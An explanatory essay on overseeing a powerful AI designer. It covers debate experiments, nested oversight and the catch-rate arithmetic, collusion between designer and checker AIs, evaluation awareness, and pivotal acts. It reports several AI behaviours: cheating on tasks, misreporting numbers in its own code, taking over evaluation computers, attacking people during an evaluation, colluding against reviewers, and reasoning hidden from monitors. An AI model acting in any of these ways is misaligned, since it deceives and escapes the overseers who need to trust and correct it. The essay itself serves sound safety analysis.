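Jiang, Chen and colleagues think rewarding AIs for persuasion is a mistake (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). In their method, two advisers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree, and either can adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the whole exchange.

The experiment used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers initially disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were small models that answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. They scored 49.2% with ordinary debate, 57.0% when shown each adviser's independent argument, and 62.1% with the new method.

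Debate did very badly here, since a judge who flipped a coin between the two advisers would be right half the time. But the judge contributed little under the new method either. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. The more accurate adviser in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions by itself, so an operator who knew which one that was could have done slightly better than the new method by always believing it.

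The method also relies on the advisers trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues warn of "agreement traps", in which both advisers settle on a wrong answer, and two dishonest advisers could create one deliberately. The method helped the weakest judges most, while somewhat stronger judges did slightly better with debate. In the factory, this kind of cooperation could help honest AIs find unintentional mistakes, but the operators would first need good reason to trust the AIs.

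### How the odds change as the gap grows

All of these experiments use one or a few sizes of capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes as the gap widens. They had many language models play games in which a *guard* tries to catch or resist a *Houdini*, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which the guard's chance of winning is

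*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* is the guard's rating in the game and *H* is Houdini's. Equal players each win half the time, and a guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by users' choices between models' answers on a public website. A small gain in general ability may improve a guard much more than a Houdini, or the reverse. In debate, where the judge is the guard, more capable judges did better on most sets of questions, but more capable debaters were no better at winning when assigned a side.

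The paper uses these trends to study *nested* oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The whole chain works only if every step does, so the chances of success multiply, as they do when a review depends on many separate answers. Shorter steps are individually safer, but there are more of them. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated how often the chain would hold across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

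- In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, it would succeed 13.5% of the time.
- In Debate, it would succeed 51.7% of the time.
- In Backdoor Code, where a guard looks for hidden misbehavior in a program, it would succeed 10.0% of the time.
- In Wargames, where a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, it would succeed 9.4% of the time.

Debate's rate of 51.7% looks far better than the rates for the other games only because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time in debate, while guessing almost never wins the others. The judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

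These estimates come from fitted lines, not actual chains, and they assume that each step is independent and that the trends continue. The models were also only playing a role, so the numbers are a poor guide to how a real escape or deception would go. The useful finding is that the direction of the trend depends on the task. Nobody has measured it for engineering design.

Backdoor Code is the game most like the factory. Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input, and the guard inspects the code. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding the ones that did. This is mildly reassuring, although the programs were short and the backdoors were often obvious to people.

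### Why the results conflict

The results disagree partly because the experiments measure different things. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper mainly measures whether the trained model solves problems better, while Elasky and colleagues measure whether the judge's verdict is right. The experiment by Wells and colleagues shows that a model can get better at solving problems while the judge's verdicts get less accurate. The factory's operators need a well-trained designer, and they also need accurate verdicts because they have to accept or refuse one particular design.

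The positions assigned to debaters also affect the results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) finds that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe. If a capable model usually believes the truth, then an experiment that assigns it a false position favors the truth, because the model argues for that position less convincingly. A designer that had chosen to deceive the operators might not have this handicap.

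The studies also differ in their judges, tasks, length limits and comparisons, often all at once. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that existing debate experiments do not generalize to other oversight methods, and proposes a common benchmark. Until researchers vary one feature at a time, a success in one study and a failure in another may not contradict each other.

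Debate tends to help when the critic has information that the judge lacks but can use, such as a passage in a story or an input that makes a program fail. It does little when the critic knows no more than the judge, and it can do harm when the judge is swayed by the tone or length of an argument.

### How much carries over to the factory

The capability gaps in these studies are small. In the main Google experiment, the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems alone, and the trained model reached 74.7%. The largest gap in Elasky and colleagues' tests was between 12.5% and 62.5%, on puzzles where the judge could try out a proposed rule on the examples. By contrast, the operators could not have designed any of the factory, and the designer may know chemistry that nobody has taught them. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters also had similar designs and training, which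 a person and a superhuman AI would not. They add that developers may use each generation of AI to judge the next, which would make a small gap realistic at each step.

The tasks are also short. A competition problem has one answer, and a critic can often refute a wrong one in a few sentences. A review of the factory would involve thousands of connected judgments, and a critique might depend on measurements that nobody had made. None of these studies asked a judge to approve a physical design or decide whether an experiment was convincing. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble where no objective answer exists, because plausible arguments become harder to tell from sound ones.

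Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could notice when something had gone wrong. For instance, they found that Bob was exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques, and they changed the rules until the training worked. The operators could adjust a debate in the same way using old designs with known faults. On the factory itself, though, they might not be able to tell a judge who was being exploited from one who was convinced.

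Few of the experiments involve flaws that someone hid on purpose. Assigned debaters defend a false answer, but they didn't design the problem around it. Alice was instructed to be wrong and produced blatant errors. Backdoor Code comes closest, but the guard's task there was to look for hidden behavior in one short program. A designer with months to work could spread a flaw across many parts of the factory, or place it where the critic was known to be weak.

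Some practical lessons carry over. The operators should get at least one independent critique, and should check its claims instead of counting it as a vote. They should be wary of a critic that never concedes. Before relying on a critic, they could use the test that Elasky and colleagues recommend to find out whether the critic recognizes bad designs better than they do, and whether they actually verify what it tells them. The test would require designs with known flaws, either from past failures or planted by the operators. Doing well would show that the critic can find the kinds of flaws people know how to plant. Since the operators may build the factory only once, they would also need the critic to be right far more often than the best judges in these experiments were.

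## How reliable must the checks be when the act can be done only once?

The operators can learn from a broken joint or a failed trial, but if the finished factory causes a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *first critical try*. In item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, his essay for MIRI, he says that people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because an unaligned AI at that level kills everyone. His first example, an AI that is smart enough to build a nanosystem and has permission to do it, describes the factory's designer.

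Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the critical try has to succeed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the much stronger claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. He sees the main difficulty as institutional, because companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment and so aren't forced to solve it in time.

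Yudkowsky accepts in the same item that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two disagree about how much of that information will still apply.

### What earlier failures can teach

Yudkowsky expects some alignment problems to appear only late, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its overseers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, then around half of all alignment problems will first appear after it (item 13). Others may appear only once an AI could overpower its makers, because until then it never has to choose whether to do so (item 14). Researchers can stage that choice for a weak AI, but he expects that training away bad behavior in the staged version would produce fixes that fail in a much more capable system.

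Christiano replies that people can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can observe the later problems and work on those. Otherwise, deception alone would be fatal, so the later problems would hardly matter. He also sees no need for a sudden jump from weak to strong AI, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

This is a good reply about training the designer, but it is less convincing about the factory, because starting a machine that can change the whole world is a much larger step than any trial in a sealed chamber.

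By November 2026, researchers had more failures to study. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes lectures in which Christiano discussed an incident at OpenAI, where AI agents the company was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano said that current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that penalizing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The incident supports his earlier prediction that people would see failures they could survive and study, but he thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

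### When average accuracy is enough

Christiano's 2021 post *Low-stakes alignment* describes a setting where oversight is much easier. A setting is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers care only about average performance over a long period.

Suppose the AI designer proposes 10,000 joints for testing and 1% of them break. The operators lose 100 cheap joints and can use the results to train the AI further. If its designs get worse, they will notice after checking a sample and can retrain it before it does much harm.

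They can't learn much from the same average about a single important decision. An AI that behaves well 9,999 times and terribly once has a success rate of 99.99%, which is excellent if the one failure breaks a joint but not if it destroys the factory.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl and colleagues, depends on this difference. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

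- The AI has become good at debate.
- An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The AI will not become much less honest during use, because developers keep training it.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Much of the factory project could meet the last condition, because the operators can repeat a measurement or discard a bad part. Starting the full factory can't meet it, so the operators would need some further check at that point even if the designer is honest on average.

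### How often would an approved design be flawed?

Here, a design is flawed if building it would cause a catastrophe, and the *catch rate* is the share of flawed designs that reviewers reject. Suppose half of all designs are flawed, and reviewers have a catch rate of 95% but also reject 10% of sound designs. Out of 200 designs, they approve 5 of the 100 flawed ones and 90 of the 100 sound ones. An approved design is therefore flawed with probability 5/95, or about 5%.

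If the catch rate is only 10%, reviewers approve 90 flawed designs and 90 sound ones, so half of the approved designs are flawed. That is the same share as before the review, because reviewers reject sound designs just as often as flawed ones.

In general, if *f* is the share of designs that are flawed, *c* is the catch rate and *s* is the share of sound designs that pass, the chance that an approved design is flawed is

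*f*(1 − *c*) / (*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*s*)

The table gives this chance when 90% of sound designs pass.

| Catch rate | If 50% of designs are flawed | If 90% are flawed | If 99% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 33% | 85% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% | 52% |

Yudkowsky's standard is a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If half of designs are flawed, reviewers meet that standard by catching more than 10% of the flawed ones. If 90% are flawed, they have to catch more than 90% of them, and if 99% are flawed, more than 99.1%.

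He therefore disagrees with the optimists about the size of the risk, not about the standard. Someone who expects a 95% catch rate and thinks half of designs are sound would put the risk at about a tenth of his limit. Yudkowsky expects the catch rate to be very low because he thinks people can't check such a design at all. He also expects present methods to produce AIs that are almost certain to kill everyone, which puts him near the top right of the table. He says anyone who could make death less than nearly certain could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. His conclusion would therefore change very little under a stricter standard but a great deal given good evidence of a high catch rate.

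The risk the operators should accept also depends on what happens if they don't build the factory. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe in that case, and assume that a sound factory would remove this risk. Building then lowers the risk only if an approved design is flawed with probability less than *r*. A design with a 33% chance of being flawed would be a large improvement if *r* is 95%, but would more than triple the risk if *r* is 10%.

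Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better. If operators thought that refusing would leave the world on that course, their break-even point would be about 50%, the same as Yudkowsky's standard. But they would also have to consider whether waiting another year would let them improve the review.

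### Submitting designs until one passes

Reviewers rarely stop after one rejection. The designer changes something and submits the design again. If every version is flawed and each review independently catches 95% of flaws, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To keep this chance below 5%, each review would need a catch rate of about 99.7%.

An honest designer poses much less of a problem. If each new design has an even chance of being sound, the first one to pass is flawed only about 5% of the time, no matter how many designs the reviewers rejected before it. The 64% applies when the designer never submits a sound design, either because it is hiding something or because it has misunderstood the science in a way that affects every version.

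The operators could limit the number of submissions. With three, the chance that a flawed version passes is about 14%. They could also treat a rejection as evidence about the designer. They might ask for a correction after an ordinary mistake, but they should stop using the designer if a flaw looks deliberate. Detailed feedback also helps a dishonest designer learn what reviewers notice.

### Checks that fail together

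A natural way to raise the catch rate is to use several checks. If five checks each catch 90% of flaws and make their mistakes independently, all five miss a flaw with probability

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

If the five are identical, they all miss the same flaws, and the chance is still 1 in 10.

Real checks would fall between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose no check can detect 1% of flaws, and the checks are independent on the rest. Together they miss about 1 flaw in 100, which is a thousand times worse than if they were fully independent. Adding a hundred more checks of the same type would hardly help. The extra checks would also reject more sound designs. If each of five independent checks passes 90% of sound designs, only 59% pass all five.

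Current AI models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that adding a model from a second company won't make the operators' checks independent. However, the questions had known answers, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models would miss the same flaw in a design.

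Checks of different types should share fewer weaknesses than checks of the same type. A strength test can fail because of a faulty instrument and an AI critic because of its training, so there is little reason to expect both to fail on the same joint. But every check may still depend on the same list of harms, in which case all of them could miss a danger nobody has thought of.

### Would the checker side with the designer?

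Checks can also fail together because the AIs cooperate. In item 35 of his essay, Yudkowsky argues that people can't rely on playing AIs against each other once those AIs can reason about one another's code. He imagines one AI that designs a nanosystem and another that checks it. Their goals differ from each other's and from people's. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker could confirm the commitment was real, it would gain more by approving a flawed design than by reporting the flaw.

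Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version for readers who don't accept this kind of reasoning. The designer hides a new AI inside the nanosystem, and the checker can see that this AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker doesn't need to trust the designer, because it can inspect the deal.

Eric Drexler argued against this in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022). He thinks whether AIs collude depends on how people set them up. Collusion is harder when there are many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, when they can't communicate freely or remember earlier tasks, and when each benefits from exposing the others' errors. Developers can choose most of these conditions.

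His argument is strongest when a single honest report can ruin the plan. Suppose ten separately trained checkers would each stay silent with probability 80%, independently. The chance that all ten stay silent is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Ten copies of one model might all make the same choice, which would leave the chance at 80%. The operators must also be able to confirm any error a checker reports, because a checker that wins by finding errors has an incentive to invent them.

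Yudkowsky's argument already includes a reply, which is that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one agent even without communicating, since each can work out what the others would do. Nobody has tested this, and his own example excludes human-level AIs because they could not verify the commitment. Drexler's conditions might therefore work up to some level of capability and fail above it. The operators would need to know whether their designer was above that level.

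Developers already treat a more ordinary version of this as a practical risk. OpenAI, for example, tests whether its agents carry out unauthorized requests from other agents.

The operators could also mix designs with planted flaws in with the real designs. A checker that stayed silent about flaws would then risk exposing itself, since the operators would know about the planted ones. This works only if the checker can't tell which designs are tests.

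### Do results from tests hold in the real case?

This arithmetic needs a catch rate, which the operators would have to estimate from tests. Suppose a checker finds the flaw in all 300 test designs. The operators can then be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such flaws, because a checker that missed 1% would have a perfect record only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

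This assumes that the real design resembles the test designs and that the checker behaves the same way on both. An AI that recognizes tests could break the second assumption. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that it could finish by cheating. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a single sentence can change a measured rate about fivefold.

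The same post describes how easily a reviewer can excuse a failure. On a wider set of tasks, the new model seemed to cheat so rarely that peralice at first thought the graders were wrongly accusing it. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. The factory's operators would be more prone to this mistake, because they can read the designer's explanation but not its files.

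Anthropic found that test awareness affected Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema argues that the company says little or nothing about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the figure to correct a test score.

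It isn't obvious whether test-aware models will behave better or worse in real use than in tests, since OpenAI's respected warnings more in real use. OpenAI also reports that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a test that works today can become less informative even if no one changes it.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the situation, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,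 that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. For the operators, this means a failed test should count heavily, and more than a passed one.

### Weaker monitoring and more capable models

Monitoring the AI's actions and written reasoning during the real task could reduce the dependence on tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

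A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its work, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. In 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The institute still finds monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Planning a hidden flaw in a factory might well take that much reasoning today, but the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing anything down is growing.

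Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. It acknowledges that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026 using only the company's internal report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

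The factory's operators couldn't use METR's main reason for reassurance, because they need a designer capable enough to produce a pivotal technology. They would have to rely instead on the safeguards and the alignment evidence, which METR found much less convincing.

A change in the catch rate between tests and the real case could matter more than anything else in the calculation. If half of designs are flawed and reviewers catch 95% of the flawed ones in tests but only 50% in the real case, the operators would think an approved design had a 5% chance of being flawed when the true chance was 36%.

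### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Some methods promise to keep errors below a chosen rate even if the AI is adversarial and conditions change. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present one that works as follows:

1. The AI proposes several actions and gives each a score, *U*. One of the options is always a harmless *baseline*, such as doing nothing.
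2. Weaker overseers score every action. The penalty, Δ, is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for the baseline.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of *U* − λΔ, where λ is its level of caution.
4. It then observes the loss, ℓ, which is 0 if the action was harmless and up to 1 if it was not, and updates its caution by the rule λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α). Here α is the target error rate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

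With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, while each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset one failure, so the system settles at no more than about one failure in 20 actions.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. The main AI proposed three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in its most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed the proposals, and each saw only four other files from the project. With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed solution 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% without the constraint.

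The safety constraints reduced the share of problems the system solved from 29.0% to 14.3%. It solved 12.0% when it always chose the quickest attempt. The result is still impressive for such poorly informed reviewers, and it held for several different targets.

The guarantee covers the average loss over many decisions. For *n* decisions, the average is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is the level at which the system always chooses the baseline. As *n* grows, the second term disappears.

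The formula doesn't help with a single decision. Suppose building the factory has a score of 1 and a penalty of 2, while doing nothing has a score and penalty of 0. The system builds if 1 − 2λ is above 0, so λ̄ = 0.5. It doesn't build if λ₀, its starting value, is 0.5 or above. If λ₀ is below 0.5, it builds, and the formula shows only that the loss is at most some number greater than 1, which we already knew because the loss can never exceed 1.

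The method also needs feedback, eventually, on whether each action did harm. Overman and Bayati show that it can cope with limited delays and random errors in this feedback, but the operators might get none until it was too late to use. They say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany separate monitoring of individual actions.

It also assumes that the baseline never does harm. In the software experiment, the baseline was a quick, honest attempt at the problem. For the factory, the obvious baseline is to build nothing, which is harmless only if no other group is about to build the AI that the pivotal act was meant to prevent.

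## Is any act both powerful enough to matter and simple enough to oversee?

The operators have so much trouble with the factory partly because they can't check the job they chose. They could ask for a different act instead if it would stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AI and people could properly check the plan for it. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists.

### The claim that there are no weak pivotal acts

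In items 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that it's easy to build something as harmless as a sponge, but a sponge won't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He gives two reasons why we can't use AI only for some task that seems safe. Sometimes the task requires dangerous thinking after all, but more often, doing it wouldn't stop other groups from building dangerous AI.

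Somebody therefore has to complete one very large task while few groups have such an AI. In his 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed this period would last three months to two years, and only if many social problems had been handled well.

Item 7 says that nobody has found a "pivotal weak use" of AI because there isn't one. His reasoning, with a point from item 9, is roughly this:

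1. People can't carry out a pivotal act today, because they face opponents who are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped.
2. An AI that makes the act possible must therefore do thinking that people couldn't do and weren't close to doing.
3. Such an AI isn't safe just because it is weak. Like a nuclear reactor, it is safe only while its design keeps it under control.

One use he considers too weak is having an AI improve public debate by posting well-informed arguments on social media. As a quick test of modest proposals, he asks why people don't start on them now without AI. He told Rohin Shah that if help with reading research papers could save the world, somebody should already be spending $50 million on it.

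A reader of the essay objected that people might check an AI's plan the way they check a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky challenged such critics to name a pivotal act that only an AI could find but people could check without being reliably fooled.

### Is this true by definition?

Part of the claim is nearly true by definition. If a weak AI is one that can't outthink people at anything relevant, it won't find a plan that people couldn't have found. But people may know how to do something and still be unable to do it because it takes too much work. Engineers knew how to prove software secure long before Claude did it for 123 libraries, but they mainly lacked the time. A very large number of AI workers with ordinary abilities could change what is possible without any ideas that a person couldn't have had.

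The operators can use a powerful AI as long as they can check its plan. Step 3 doesn't rule this out, because an AI can be far better than people at finding an answer that is still easy to check. Yudkowsky therefore also has to claim that every sufficiently powerful act requires a plan too complicated for people to check. This is an empirical claim, and one sufficiently powerful act with a plan people can check would refute it.

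He seems to regard it that way himself, since he writes that nothing on his list is impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

His evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and failed to find one (item 11). How much this shows depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a checkable pivotal act exists. If the search had a 50% chance of finding one if one existed, its failure lowers that probability to one in three, or to one in eleven if the search had a 90% chance.

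Outsiders can't easily judge the search because much of it is private, and the acts people discuss openly may not be the best anyone has thought of. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had in mind a particular act that would be easier to align than destroying GPUs. He didn't name it because he thought it was equally far outside what is politically acceptable.

### One attempt to answer the challenge

A reader answered the challenge with a plan in which the AI writes only one program, a fast and accurate simulator of atoms. Human engineers then design machines themselves, using the simulator to test their ideas. Their final product would be a scanner detailed enough to copy researchers' brains into computers, as in Arbital's example of a pivotal act.

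The reader suggested several ways to check the simulator:

- Run it beside a slower simulator that people already trust, and search hard for cases where the two disagree.
- Require computer-checked proofs that it conserves energy and momentum and that its errors stay within stated limits.
- Require it to take the same time on every design, so that the AI can't steer the engineers by making some designs slower to test.
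- Prove that the computer and the programming language are secure, in case the program contains a hidden attacker.

This is an improvement on the factory. The operators would check a program against known laws of physics, and people would make the design choices, so an AI would find it much harder to slip in a machine of its own. Some of these checks also look more practical now that AI systems can write long proofs about software.

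The plan still has gaps, and its author pointed out some of them. Small errors can grow in a large simulation, so agreement on small cases guarantees little about a whole machine. The AI has to be good enough to write the simulator but not good enough to get past its supervisors through the code alone. The author found this plausible but had no argument ready to convince others. Good checking lets people reject a bad program, but it doesn't make the AI write a good one. The AI could report that it lacked the computing power, and the operators might not know whether to believe it.

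Another reader generalized the idea to *platforms*, tools that remove whatever slows people down in a chosen field. AlphaFold 2 is an early example, which is useful and harmless but far too weak to be pivotal. The reader noted that platforms help only with problems that people could eventually solve themselves, and that a tool for alignment researchers might help people build dangerous AI just as much.

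The simulator weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that critics have nothing specific to offer, but it doesn't refute him, because nobody knows whether engineers could finish the scanner before a rival caught up.

### Help with alignment research

In 2021, Ngo proposed a different act, having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than designing nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He said that if an AI could do that safely, it would make more sense to use it for some other pivotal act that needed less alignment.

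Shah suggested more modest help from AI assistants, which could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as a readable program, or search for inputs that make another AI behave badly. People can check much of this work. For example, if an assistant reports that some input makes a model lie, they can try the input.

Yudkowsky replied that "AI helping with alignment" can mean very different things. An AI that could produce a complete, reliable method for building a safe superintelligence would be pivotal, but also capable enough to kill everyone. An AI that summarizes papers would be safe but would change little. He grouped Shah's tools with the many existing ideas for seeing inside neural networks, which he supports trying but doesn't expect to be enough. He said that even if the tools worked, developers might get clear evidence that their AI was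 planning to kill them and still have no way to make it stop. Shah answered that developers could train the AI on the bad cases the tools found.

Yudkowsky also said that an AI weak enough to be safe but able to do world-saving work is like water that isn't wet. The comparison assumes what he has to show, which is that an AI able to do such work would also be dangerous.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicts that AI systems will generate ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He accepts that this doesn't eliminate the problem.

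Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's article, doubted that AI research and alignment research would speed up together. It may be much easier to state the goals of AI research formally, and so to produce training data for it. Her objection is serious because developers can measure whether a new model solves more problems than the old one, but they have no comparable measure of whether it would stay honest if it were much more capable.

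### Does any one act have to be pivotal?

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to search for a single decisive act, because aligned AI systems could lower the risk in several ways at once. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Insecure computers are a plausible example of free energy, since an AI could take them over to run more copies of itself.

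Whether this is enough depends on whether the contributions keep adding up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year. The chance of getting through 50 years is then

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Halving the yearly risk once and leaving it at 2.5% raises that chance only to about 28%. But if the yearly risk halves every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 90%, however long the world lasts. The yearly improvements would together do what a pivotal act is supposed to do, though none would be pivotal alone. Yudkowsky would reply that the yearly risk is rising, because building a dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper. He expects that two years after one group can destroy the world, five more will be able to.

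Christiano also objects to the politics of pivotal acts. Many of Yudkowsky's examples require an AI company to gain overwhelming power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the company dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Christiano also thinks persuading governments to restrict computers would be an unusual success, but he gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival.

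Kosoy shares some of this dislike of the term, which she thinks carries too many assumptions and starts unproductive political arguments. She prefers *AI defense system*, meaning a defense against unaligned AI. That leaves open what form the defense would take, but people would still have to build an aligned AI capable enough to provide it. A defense system would also have to keep running as long as the danger lasted, whereas the appeal of a bounded task is that the AI finishes and stops.

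### Candidate acts compared

The table compares five candidates and uses "pivotal" in its strict sense.

| Act | Power | What a supervisor would have to check | Checks that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying computing hardware | Pivotal if it is complete and nobody can rebuild | That the machines find every target worldwide, damage nothing else and then stop | Tests of parts and small enclosed trials, but none of the full operation |
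| Molecular manufacturing | Not pivotal alone, but could supply the means for a pivotal act | What an unfamiliar machine will do, including at full scale | Staged trials, rough simulations, proofs about limited properties |
| Alignment research | Pivotal only if it solves the problem and every developer uses the solution | That a method will work on AIs more capable than any tested so far | Proofs of theorems, experiments on current models, expert criticism |
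| Proved-secure software | Useful for defense, not pivotal | That the specification covers what matters | Proof checkers and fuzz tests, both strong |
| Human cognitive enhancement | Possibly pivotal in the long run, if others wait | That people become wiser as well as cleverer, without lasting harm | Medical trials and tests of ability, with slow and weak evidence about judgment |

Of the five acts in the table, the one that would change the world least has the strongest checks. For an act that would directly stop other groups, the supervisor has to predict how machines will behave all over the world. This pattern fits Yudkowsky's claim, but five examples can't establish a rule, and the acts are hard to check for different reasons. Alignment research is hard to check because it concerns AIs that don't exist yet, and enhancement because its effects on people take years to appear.

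Yudkowsky himself came to favor enhancement. In a reply to Kosoy's review, he wrote that humanity should "back off and augment" its intelligence before going further with AI. When asked how the enhanced people would then solve alignment, he said they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes fail. Enhancement would take far longer than a rival needs to catch up, so it makes sense only if something else stops AI development first.

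### What the results of 2026 change

The Riemann proof is a clear case of an AI doing something no person had managed and a small program confirming the result. But the proof isn't pivotal, as Arbital's entry on pivotal acts had pointed out in advance.

Yudkowsky had allowed for results like this. In 2021, Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said that if proving theorems could somehow save the world, without anyone having to explain the theorems to people, that research would "immediately trump everything else". He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of one hard conjecture. He thought an AI that had learned a huge number of fairly shallow patterns might manage the proof.

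The results of 2026 support a point he had already half conceded, that work in mathematics can be both powerful and checkable. They are evidence against the view that people can never check work beyond their own ability. They do little to weaken item 7, because nobody has found a theorem whose proof would stop other groups from building a dangerous AI.

Software that has been proved secure comes closer. It would remove some of the opportunities an escaped AI could exploit, and it could help AI companies prevent theft of their models. But a group with its own chips could still train a dangerous AI on perfectly secure computers. On Christiano's view, secure software is a worthwhile contribution, while on Yudkowsky's it is one more measure that doesn't stop the rival laboratory.

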